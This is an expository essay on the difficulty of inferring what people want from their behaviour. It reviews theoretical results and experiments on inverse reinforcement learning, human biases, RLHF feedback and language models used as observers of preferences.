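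Their argument starts from the policy. Anyone with a planner and a reward function that fit Ruth can reconstruct her policy by running the planner on the reward function, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But anyone with the policy can also build the degenerate pairs with a short instruction. The greedy pair, for example, needs only a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

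A similar argument applies to the correct explanation, whatever it is. If we reverse the sign of its reward function and make the planner reverse it back, the new pair also fits Ruth's behaviour. This adds about two minus signs to the program, so a simplicity prior barely distinguishes what Ruth wants from the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove outright that the degenerate pairs fit any policy, but their result about simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of Ruth is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. Switching between two languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the constructions above add no more than c bits. For those languages, they prove that the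 degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair that fits, and that reversing both signs changes the complexity by at most c. They leave it to intuition how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable.

They conjecture, but don't prove, that the correct explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three mostly qualitative arguments for this. First, a full account of human error needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include facts like these, with the right numbers. Second, people disagree about what counts as an error. American and Indian observers gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some people changed their minds about which of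 two gambles was rational after hearing an argument. An explanation of Ruth's behaviour would therefore also contain information about whoever made it. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour.

The conjecture matters because it could change which explanation the prior favours. Suppose c is 20 bits. The proved result then allows the correct explanation to be 20 bits shorter than the greedy one, and a prior that halves with every extra bit would favour the correct explanation by about a million to one. If the conjecture is true and Ruth's weaknesses take thousands of extra bits to describe, the same prior favours the greedy explanation by more than 2^1000 to one. I think the conjecture is probably right, because a list of someone's mistakes contains many judgements that their behaviour doesn't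 settle.

The sign reversal holds whether or not the conjecture is true, but it is the easiest part of the problem to fix. An observer only has to assume that people usually get more of what they want than they would if they were trying to fail.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains even if long running times count against an explanation. Some people suggested to them requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This requirement would exclude the three degenerate pairs above, but one could build other degenerate pairs by using the reflex explanation for half of Ruth's life and the greedy one for the rest.

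### Unlimited data and computation

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had argued in a 2015 blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, that inferring someone's goals would be hard even with unlimited data and computing power. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, cite the post and Armstrong and Mindermann for the point that infinite data cannot reveal the true reward function if the planner could be anything.

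With enough data and computing power, a machine could predict everything Ruth does and imitate her perfectly, but it would then eat cake at nine, as she does. To help her do better than she does by herself, the machine has to identify which of her actions are mistakes, and it could predict all her actions without doing that.

Information about how a person makes decisions might help to identify their preferences when behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his behaviour that he will probably win. These aims are opposites here, but either could lead her to call. If we could read the algorithm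 that Alice follows, we could check whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour to predict who will win.

Reading Alice's algorithm works only if we know what its parts stand for, and nobody can yet label the parts of a human brain that way. In real life we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this would already rely on many assumptions about how people like Alice behave.

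### Learning a person's mistakes from known rewards

When the planner is unknown, an obvious approach is to learn it from cases where the rewards are known. If Ruth is playing chess, we can be fairly sure she wants to win. Her losing moves then show how she goes wrong, and an observer can correct for the same weaknesses when working out what she wants elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues tested this in simulation. Their demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares held rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a few steps ahead, some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones. Each type also had a version that chose at random in the way noisy rationality describes. A neural network learned from 7,000 grids with known rewards how a demonstrator planned, then inferred the rewards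 on 1,000 others. The researchers scored the network by how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards.

On average, learning the planner this way recovered about 90% of the maximum. The same network recovered about 80% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67% when it assumed perfect planning. These results support learning the planner, but the neural network was an inexact model of planning. With perfect demonstrators, it recovered only 87%, while an exact calculation that assumed perfect planning recovered 98%.

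The exact calculation also did better on the demonstrators who gave in to small rewards, recovering 96 to 97% against the network's 91 to 92%. It wrongly assumed that these demonstrators planned perfectly, but such a mistake can evidently do little damage if people still mostly end up where they want to be. On noisily rational demonstrators, however, the exact calculation recovered 9%, while the learned planner recovered 91%.

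Shah and colleagues also tried the method without known rewards. The network started as a perfect planner, then adjusted both its planner and its rewards to fit the behaviour, and it recovered about 86%. Without that starting point, it recovered less than 3%. This is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The data could improve a rough assumption that people choose fairly well but couldn't replace it.

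Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner. They train a network on pairs of behaviour and known reward to infer the reward directly from the behaviour. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm reached towards a goal without picking anything up. The network inferred a reward function from these gestures, and a second robot trained on that function covered about 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress. Schwarzer and colleagues also report nearly perfect scores on Shah and colleagues' grids.

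They prove that with enough data, the inferred rewards approach the best estimate that the behaviour allows. That estimate can still be wrong for everybody. Suppose 70% of the people in the training data who eat cake every night love it, with a reward of 1, and the other 30% wish they didn't eat it, with a reward of −1. If nothing in their behaviour distinguishes the two groups, the network will give each person a reward of 0.4. It will treat Ruth as somebody who quite likes cake, although nobody in these data feels that way.

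The proof also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training data. Shah and colleagues need a comparable assumption, that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They call it strong because people probably have different biases for different tasks. For example, Ruth might plan well when she plays chess but not when she decides whether to eat cake.

Relying on known rewards raises another problem. Both sets of experiments used artificial demonstrators whose rewards the researchers had set, so the labels were certain to be correct. With people, someone has to label what they wanted. This is fairly easy for chess, although a parent playing against a small child may be trying to lose. For dieters choosing whether to eat cake, the observer would already need to know what many of them wanted, which is what the method was supposed to find out.

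### Errors as costs of thinking

Another reply is that many apparent mistakes are sensible ways to save time and effort. Someone who always worked out the best option would often lose more by thinking than she gained by choosing better. *Resource-rational* models therefore assume that people choose the way of thinking that gives them the most reward after subtracting a penalty for the time and effort it takes. This assumption restricts the planner, because each of Ruth's errors has to save her time or effort.

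The restriction is only as strong as the observer's knowledge of how much effort thinking takes. Suppose abstaining is worth 3 units more to Ruth than cake, but the effort of stopping to think about her diet when she is tired subtracts 4. She eats the cake, which is the right choice under the model. She would also eat it if thinking took no effort and she preferred cake by 1 unit. In the first case she would welcome a plan made in advance that saved her the effort, but in the second she would find it annoying. An observer who is free to assume any level of effort can make either explanation fit her choice, so the observer needs other evidence of how much effort thinking takes.

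Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this approach could in theory explain many biases as good solutions for the environments in which humans evolved, but they think working it out in practice would be extremely difficult. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. A taste for sugar was useful when food was scarce, so an observer who assumed Ruth shared evolution's goals might see nothing wrong with her eating cake every night. The objection has less force against a model that measures the time and effort thinking takes now and leaves out evolution, but such a model still requires some independent evidence of what Ruth wants.

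### Assumptions adopted openly

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which cannot come from observation alone. People evidently have some already, since they constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Because the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Philosophers have discussed the related idea that understanding people at all requires assuming that they are mostly reasonable.

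Designers could write such assumptions down. For example, a machine might assume that what Ruth says about her eating when she is calm counts for more than what she does when there is cake on the table. It would then choose the fourth explanation and help her keep cake out of the house. The assumption is reasonable, but it would fail a woman who enjoys her cake and talks about dieting only because her family expects it. No record of Ruth's behaviour could settle whether the assumption suits her, because the machine would use the assumption to interpret the record.

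People can at least see an explicit assumption and object to it. Noisy rationality also assumes something, that what people do most often is what they most want, but this is easy to mistake for a neutral statistical convenience. Agreement between observers is also weaker support for an assumption than it seems. The American and Indian observers presumably agreed more with people from their own country than with people from the other, and a machine that learned its assumptions from one group would apply them to everybody.

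### Small errors in the assumed planner

A roughly correct planner may not be good enough, as an example from Shah and colleagues shows. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and still misses the deadline. Her mistake was to underestimate how long the work would take. A machine that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing at three in the morning. It could then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

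Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out how bad such errors can get. Ruth's true planner g turns her true reward function R\* into her policy. The machine assumes a planner f, and settles on a reward function R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R\*)

The scale for comparing R′ with R\* runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, around 0.5 they are almost unrelated, and at 1 they rank all policies in opposite orders.

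One of their theorems shows that, for any planner that responds continuously to rewards, including a noisily rational one, two policies can be arbitrarily close even when the reward functions behind them are almost opposite. Suppose β = 1 and Ruth prefers tea by 0.01 units. She then chooses tea on 50.25% of mornings. If she preferred coffee by 0.01 units, she would choose tea on 49.75%, so a small error in the observed frequency could make one preference look like the other. This confusion is harmless because she hardly cares which drink she gets. On Skalse and Abate's scale it is still a complete reversal, because the scale ignores how much is at stake.

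Their result about patience is more worrying. If the machine assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the inferred reward function can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated function. In the street-corner example, suppose Ruth chooses as if going left were worth 1 unit more than going right. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the machine assumes 0.91. One reward function that fits her choices gives her −909 units for turning left and 1,000 in the café one step later, since 0.91 × 1,000 − 909 = 1. With her real discount factor, the same rewards make going left worth 9 units less than going right, since 0.90 × 1,000 − 909 = −9. A machine that adopted this reward function and then corrected the discount factor would send her right.

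Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about where actions lead. An error in β matters much less. A machine that assumes β is 2 when it is actually 1 will estimate Ruth's preference for tea at half its true strength, but it will still infer that she prefers tea.

The café example works only because the reward function contains two huge amounts that nearly cancel, and a loss of 909 units for turning a corner is unrealistic. A prior that made such rewards unlikely would avoid the error. Skalse and Abate accept that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which a single bad pair of reward functions is enough for a method to fail. They suggest that limiting the reward functions under consideration may help, as long as the true one is still included. So the theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often a machine with sensible priors would go badly wrong.

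Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a similar result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate criticise how the paper measures the distance between reward functions, and note that many of its results rely on a technical condition that may not usually hold.

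Large, systematic errors can occur even with ordinary reward functions. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate studied which errors each standard model can tolerate. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, the paper showed that assuming noisy rationality reliably identifies the best actions only if people take those actions most often. Suppose Ruth wants to abstain from cake but eats it on five evenings out of seven. With β = 1, the machine infers that she prefers cake by about 0.9 units, and it becomes more confident with each similar week.

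Mistakes can also be informative if the observer knows what kind they are. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a person standing near a hole with a prize on either side. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so the observer can't learn which one that is. An optimist heads for the prize she likes better. But an observer who wrongly assumed she was rational would have to conclude that the prize was worth the danger to her.

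### People who are still learning what they like

So far Ruth has known what she wants, even when she has failed to act on it, but people often have to find out what they want. Someone new to a film service may try musicals, westerns and documentaries before she discovers that she likes thrillers best, and an observer can learn little about her tastes from her early choices. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer when the person sees how rewarding each choice was but the observer sees only the choices.

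These results cover two kinds of learner. A *no-regret* learner may make many mistakes, but her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can easily do nearly as well by copying her previous choice each time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most one unit more than hers. The observer can therefore learn which option is best.

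Someone who watches a thriller every night from the start may care for nothing else, or she may like all films equally. As with a perfect chooser who drinks tea every morning, the observer can't learn how strongly, if at all, she prefers her usual choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can tell these cases apart, so in the worst case the error in the inferred rewards never shrinks, however long the observer watches her. If thrillers are unavailable one evening, the observer doesn't know what she would like instead.

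Their other learner chooses by noisy rationality, using her current estimates of the rewards, which gradually become accurate. She still sometimes chooses worse options, so the observer can infer how she compares the options by counting how often she has chosen each one and working backwards through the noisy-rationality formula.

Suppose thrillers are worth 2 units more to her than musicals and β = 1, so that once she knows her own taste she watches a thriller on 88% of evenings. For the first 20 evenings she doesn't know her taste yet and picks each half the time. After 100 evenings, thrillers make up about 80% of her choices, and the observer estimates a difference of 1.4 units. After 1,000 evenings they make up 87%, and the estimate has risen to 1.9, because the early experiments are a smaller share of her choices.

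Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks in this way if the learner's estimates improve fast enough. The guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every option at least once, and it is weak for options she rarely picks. The observer also has to know β. Some other guarantees for this learner, including one for identifying the best option, are still conjectures.

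They recognise that noisy rationality isn't a good model of people with limited powers of thought, since their learner has to end up with accurate estimates of her rewards. Both learners also get better at choosing what they want, which is a strong assumption about the planner. A dieter who gives in every evening may never improve. If Ruth ate cake every night for a year, an observer that assumed she was either kind of learner would conclude that she had tried dieting and discovered she preferred cake.

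## Laboratory experiments on recovering preferences

It is hard to test how well these methods work on real people, because no experimenter can observe what a person really wants. A psychologist could record Ruth's evenings and run an inference method on the recording, but couldn't check the result directly against what she wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out in *Human irrationality* that asking volunteers to report their own reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because biases may affect the reports as well as the behaviour. A method that agrees with a mistaken report will be scored as correct even though it is wrong.

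Researchers have three substitutes for the missing answer:

| Where the "true" preference comes from | What the experiment can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers program it into a simulated chooser | Whether a method recovers it | Whether people choose as the simulation does |
| Researchers assign people a goal | How people turn a known goal into choices | What people want when nobody has assigned a goal |
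| Other people judge what the chooser wants | Whether a method agrees with ordinary judgement | Whether the judges are right |

### Simulated choosers with known biases

The example of the optimist beside the hole, who reveals which prize she prefers by taking a risk, comes from a larger set of simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan. They began with a perfectly rational planner and changed one part of it at a time. Some versions acted partly at random, some overestimated their control over chance events, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about outcomes. Others valued losses differently from gains, judged an experience mainly by its best moment, or were short-sighted in one of three ways.

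In the first test, a chooser moved among ten situations with two possible actions in each. An observer that knew the type and strength of the chooser's bias watched up to 30 moves and assigned probabilities to 64 possible reward functions. For every type of bias except the one about gains and losses, at least one strength let the observer learn more than it could from a perfectly rational chooser.

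A driving simulation helps explain this. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much she cared about speed. If she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars whichever reward function she had. If she planned only three steps ahead, she still merged unless she cared a lot about speed, in which case she left the road to overtake. The observer started with a probability of 25% on the true reward function. Its geometric average probability, converted from the reported scores, was still about 25% after watching the far-sighted driver, but 50% after watching the short-sighted one. Chan, Critch and Dragan suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots.

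The benefit depends on the observer knowing about the bias. When the observer assumed noisy rationality instead, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for her to take into account. The observer concluded that she valued the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

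A roughly correct model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. An observer that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness also did better in many cases.

These results look more alarming than those of Shah and colleagues, whose exact calculation did well with demonstrators who gave in to small temptations, even though it wrongly assumed that they planned perfectly. Different scoring probably explains part of the gap. Shah and colleagues measured how much reward a planner could collect using the inferred reward function, while Chan, Critch and Dragan measured the probability the observer gave to the true one, a score that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An assistant could do badly on the second measure and still be useful, at least until its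 user's circumstances changed.

Neither set of simulations can show which biases people have. Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulations partly because real people have a mixture of biases, some of them still undiscovered.

### People with an assigned goal

Researchers can study real people and still know their correct preferences by assigning those preferences in advance. Knox and colleagues did this in the experiment that accompanied their analysis of car clips. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and taught them to manage a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. In the game, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. An ordinary move cost $1, but a coin on the square cancelled that cost.

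Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. In one clip, a van might shuttle between two coins for three moves without losing money, while in the other, a van drives three squares towards the destination and loses $3. Someone who adds up the money within each clip will prefer the first van, while someone who compares the quality of the driving will prefer the second because it moves towards the destination.

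The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people, and quality of driving explained them better than money within the clip did. Given the true rewards, a formula based on quality of driving assigned an average probability of about 57% to the answers people gave, compared with 54% for a formula based on money and 50% for guessing. (These are again geometric averages, calculated from the reported losses.) The advantage is real but small, and even with the true rewards neither formula predicted single answers well, perhaps partly because some of the pairs were close. With enough answers, both formulas led to reward functions that produced nearly optimal driving, so a good inference is possible even when individual answers are unreliable.

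Knox and colleagues excluded people who scored poorly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This is a sensible check on whether people had adopted the assigned goal, but it wouldn't work in a study of people's own preferences, where a strange answer might reflect a strange preference. The assigned goal may also conflict with a person's own. Someone who dislikes the idea of running over a sheep may treat it as worse than losing $50, and the analysis would count this as an error.

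### Training people to fit the machine's assumptions

If a formula doesn't match how people compare clips, researchers can change the formula or try to change how people compare them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach with the delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a machine learns from people's comparisons.

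In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward next to it, 43 saw how far the driving fell short of the best possible, and 42 saw neither number. Showing either number moved people's answers towards the formula based on that number. The experiment was only a demonstration, since a machine that could display the numbers would already know the reward function.

They then trained groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities, and the answers again moved towards the matching formula. When the researchers switched to a new spaceship game, the training still worked for total reward but not for quality of driving. They suspect people were tired, because quality of driving is harder to calculate.

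The simplest method was to change the question. The control group of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and their answers showed a small but statistically significant shift towards total reward. A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and their shift towards quality of driving was too small to distinguish from chance.

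New wording could also have effects that the researchers didn't intend. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up. The only significant shift was towards judging the decision itself. With ten people in each group, these results give only a rough idea of the effect a given question will have.

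Better agreement with a formula usually helped the machine learn a reward function that produced good driving. The exception was people trained to add up the rewards within each clip. They did so reliably, but the machine learned less useful reward functions from them than from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability. As Knox and colleagues explain, adding the same amount to the reward for every move leaves all comparisons between equally long clips unchanged. But if the amount is $2, an ordinary move earns $1 instead of costing $1, and the best plan is to drive around forever without delivering anything.

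Depending on what researchers want to know, such training either improves their measurement or changes what they are measuring. In these experiments everyone had learned the same reward function, so the researchers could check whether the answers became better evidence of it. They couldn't check Ruth's answers this way, because her own preferences aren't known in advance. If she chooses pie when someone asks which dinner she prefers, and salad when someone asks which dinner reflects better decision-making, the second answer is evidence of what she thinks she ought to choose, not a more accurate measurement of what she prefers. That evidence could be more useful to an assistant, but a designer who had trained her to answer this way would be wrong to report that she prefers salad.

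The experiments also can't show whether training would alter a person's own preferences, because the researchers held the reward function fixed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other studies in which people overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train a system. They suggest asking several kinds of question and keeping the answers separate. In their example, answers to one kind show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers to another show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. This seems a better use of their findings than training everyone to answer one question.

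### Human judges and a walk past the doughnut shop

People spend much of their lives working out what others want, so their judgements are an obvious standard for a machine. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tested a method for inferring preferences against this standard. The method allows for false beliefs and temptation.

They modelled temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and the steps are days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person would rather have $100 today. But she would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, until the thirtieth day comes and she changes her mind. A *naive* person doesn't foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* one does and plans around it.

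Each candidate explanation of someone's behaviour specifies what she wants, what she believes, how impatient she is, whether she foresees her own impatience, and how randomly she acts. The method then applies Bayes' rule to her moves, as the machine did with Ruth's cups of tea.

In the main example, a person walks through a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Suppose, for illustration, that this person is Ruth, who values doughnuts at 10 and a meal at the vegetarian café at 19, with k = 1. The café is eight steps away, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. Another branch of the doughnut shop is five steps away in a different direction. At the start, the café is worth 19/9, or about 2.1, and the nearer branch is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, so she sets off for the café. After five steps, the doughnut shop on her route is one step away and worth 10/2 = 5, while the café is three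 steps away and worth 19/4 = 4.75, so she eats doughnuts instead.

A perfectly rational Ruth wouldn't have taken this route, because she would have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted doughnuts and reached the café if she wanted to eat there. The method therefore infers either that she acts very randomly or that she is naive and prefers the café. It also infers roughly how much she prefers it, since in this example she would have gone straight to the nearer branch if the café had been worth less than 15, and walked past the doughnuts if it had been worth more than 20.

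If Ruth were sophisticated, she might take a longer route to avoid the doughnuts. If that route led towards a closed noodle shop, an observer who saw only the detour could also explain it by supposing that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café before. They rated four explanations of the walker's route. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for the direct route and avoiding temptation for the detour.

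In the second experiment, 31 people wrote their own explanations of the direct route and 40 of the detour, without being given any background. Some wrote that the walker hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop, or liked the second one better. Explanations based on mistaken beliefs or simple preferences were more common than temptation, and the method also rated them as more probable. Temptation explains the walk only if the value of the café falls within a narrow range, as it did for Ruth. People and the method agreed on the three most probable of the four types of explanation, which is encouraging, though the test was fairly lenient.

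The third experiment most closely resembles the problem of Ruth's cake. Fifty people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and take the detour to the café once. The method gave a probability of 59% that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A method that did not account for temptation would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the detour as random.

Evans and colleagues describe the 54% as a majority, but their margin of error is seven percentage points, so the true split could easily be even. The result is evidence against the idea that people simply assume others prefer whatever they choose most often. But it doesn't show that people can reliably distinguish what someone prefers from what tempts them, because almost half of the participants concluded that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

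In 2011, the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum had already compared a Bayesian model with human judges in a similar setting (described in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025). They showed people the paths of characters looking for food trucks. The characters couldn't see every truck from where they stood, and some trucks were missing. People and the model had to infer both what a character liked and what she expected to find, and their answers correlated strongly.

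To see how movement can reveal both, suppose a character walks past a Chinese food truck to look round a corner, finds an empty parking space, and comes back to eat Chinese food. She probably hoped to find something she liked better. A record of her lunches would list only Chinese food, not the meal she wanted most.

### Language models as observers

Language models can also judge what people want from what they do, but agreement between a language model and a person may mean only that they make the same mistakes. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested this with models from 2024. They first asked the models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles. They compared both the choices and the predictions with a rational benchmark, which always chose the gamble with the highest average payout (expected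 value). People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with this benchmark, but GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with it when the model reasoned step by step. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual choices was 0.61. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen than its predictions for people were.

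Liu and colleagues then used 47 examples in which someone picks one set of objects from several and an observer infers what she likes. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97, probably because people also assume others are more rational than they really are. This is a serious problem for experiments that use human judges as the standard, because a method could get a nearly perfect score by making the same mistaken assumption.

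Later models may make different assumptions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that as models become larger and more advanced, their responses become more human-like in tasks about preferences, though often rational in tasks about beliefs. But a model that chooses as people do may still infer the wrong reasons for people's choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) makes the related point that similar choices by models and humans don't show that the same process produced them.

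Gelpí and colleagues combine a language model with the Bayesian method used for the food trucks. The language model proposes hypotheses about what a person wants and predicts how she would act under each one. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each hypothesis after each move. They tested this on a case in which a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and returns to the Chinese one, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. Her route suggests that she likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

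This was one of 20 hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 5%. With the combined method, GPT-4o raised this hypothesis's probability to 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly and 11.9% when asked to reason step by step. When the person took the same walk and turned back even though the Japanese restaurant was open, the combined method gave the hypothesis a probability of only 0.3%.

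In tests with ten walks and seven language models, the combined method's answers always correlated with an exact Bayesian calculation (coefficients from about 0.55 to 0.94). The models' answers to direct questions did not correlate significantly with it. But Gelpí and colleagues had no human judgements for this task. They infer that their method matches human intuition because it matches the calculation, and because a similar calculation matched people's judgements in the food-truck study. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that even a perfect match with human intuition wouldn't show that the inference was right.

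A separate test with 300 scenes of a person searching for objects in a flat did include human answers. Human participants identified the person's goal correctly 74% of the time, the combined method 67.5%, and GPT-4 alone 34%. The combined method was weakest when the person had a false belief about where something was, getting 46.6% of those cases right, against 76.7% for human participants and 68% for a rival method. When inferring preferences, an observer who misses a false belief will tend to explain the resulting mistake as something the person wanted.

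Engineers have begun to apply the same idea to robots. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot see a construction from different sides, and the robot doesn't know what she is trying to build. A language model predicts what she would do under each possible goal, compares the predictions with what she has done, and updates the robot's estimate of her goal.

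### Scoring consistency instead

Researchers can measure how consistent a person's choices are without knowing what the person wants. In a budget experiment, a person divides money between goods at a series of prices, and the experimenter checks whether the choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Small contradictions should count less than large ones, so economists often use a score, based on Afriat's work, that measures how much the person's budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear.

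Ruth's contradictory purchases of tea and biscuits have a score of 0.8. She spent £10 each day, when the other day's basket would have cost £8. If we pretend she had just under £8 to spend each day, she couldn't have afforded the other basket on either day, and her purchases no longer conflict. A score of 1 means there were no contradictions.

According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT made more coherent budget choices than human subjects in several domains. But a short program that always spent half its budget on tea and half on biscuits would score a perfect 1 for coherence without wanting either. Ruth would also score well if she bought cake every day while trying to diet. A low score is evidence that no stable ranking explains someone's choices, but we can't conclude from a high score that they would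 endorse the ranking.

### Options, time and stakes

Small tasks let researchers test a single cause. Gelpí and colleagues could open or close the Japanese restaurant and leave everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real person's past. Small tasks also expose faults in a method. If it can't infer why someone walked past an open restaurant, it is unlikely to infer why she left her job.

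Success is harder to interpret, partly because the experimenter usually supplies the list of options. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that people must work out what else someone could have done before they can infer anything from what she did, and that standard tests skip this step. The paper uses a language model to generate the alternatives from the situation, the observed action and the question the observer is trying to answer. This makes it possible to study richer situations, but the inference then depends on which alternatives the model produces. If Ruth stays at home on Saturday, an observer who thinks the alternative was a party will infer something different from one who thinks it was a visit to her mother.

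The tasks are also short. The temptation on the way to the café lasts for a few steps, whereas Ruth has been trying to give up smoking for ten years. Her friends believe she wants to stop based on evidence from those years, such as her earlier attempts and what she says the morning after each one fails, and a grid of restaurants contains no comparable evidence.

Finally, the people in these experiments had little at stake. Those who directed the van had no interest in its deliveries, and those who judged the walker faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Purchase records and app logs cover years of people spending their own money and time, but researchers cannot rerun those years with one condition changed, such as whether a noodle shop is open.

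## Field data from choices and surroundings

Companies already infer preferences on an enormous scale from records of everyday life. They usually judge an inference by whether it predicts what people do next.

### Route preferences from 110 million trips

Navigation is one of the clearest successes. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used about 110 million routes to infer what drivers and riders of mopeds and scooters care about when they travel. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of.

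The method treats the road network as a Markov decision process with about 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. Every stretch has a penalty, and travellers want to reach their destination with the lowest total penalty. The starting penalties come from expected travel times, plus amounts that engineers set by hand for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The method predicts the routes people would take under those penalties and compares them with the routes they took. It then adjusts the penalties to make the real routes more likely, and repeats the process.

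The predictions use noisy rationality, with a modification that saves computing time. The simulated traveller chooses noisily for the first ten steps and then follows the best-scoring route. This version trained 70% faster than one that applied noisy rationality to the whole journey, and it predicted routes slightly better. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing the next few turns and approximating the rest.

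They tested the method on trips from different dates and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route. Worldwide, accuracy for driving rose from 42.8% with the hand-set penalties to 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. For two-wheelers in nine test cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, which they report as a 24% improvement. The average overlap between predicted and actual driving routes rose less, from 69% to 72%, so many of the predictions counted as wrong had already matched most of the route.

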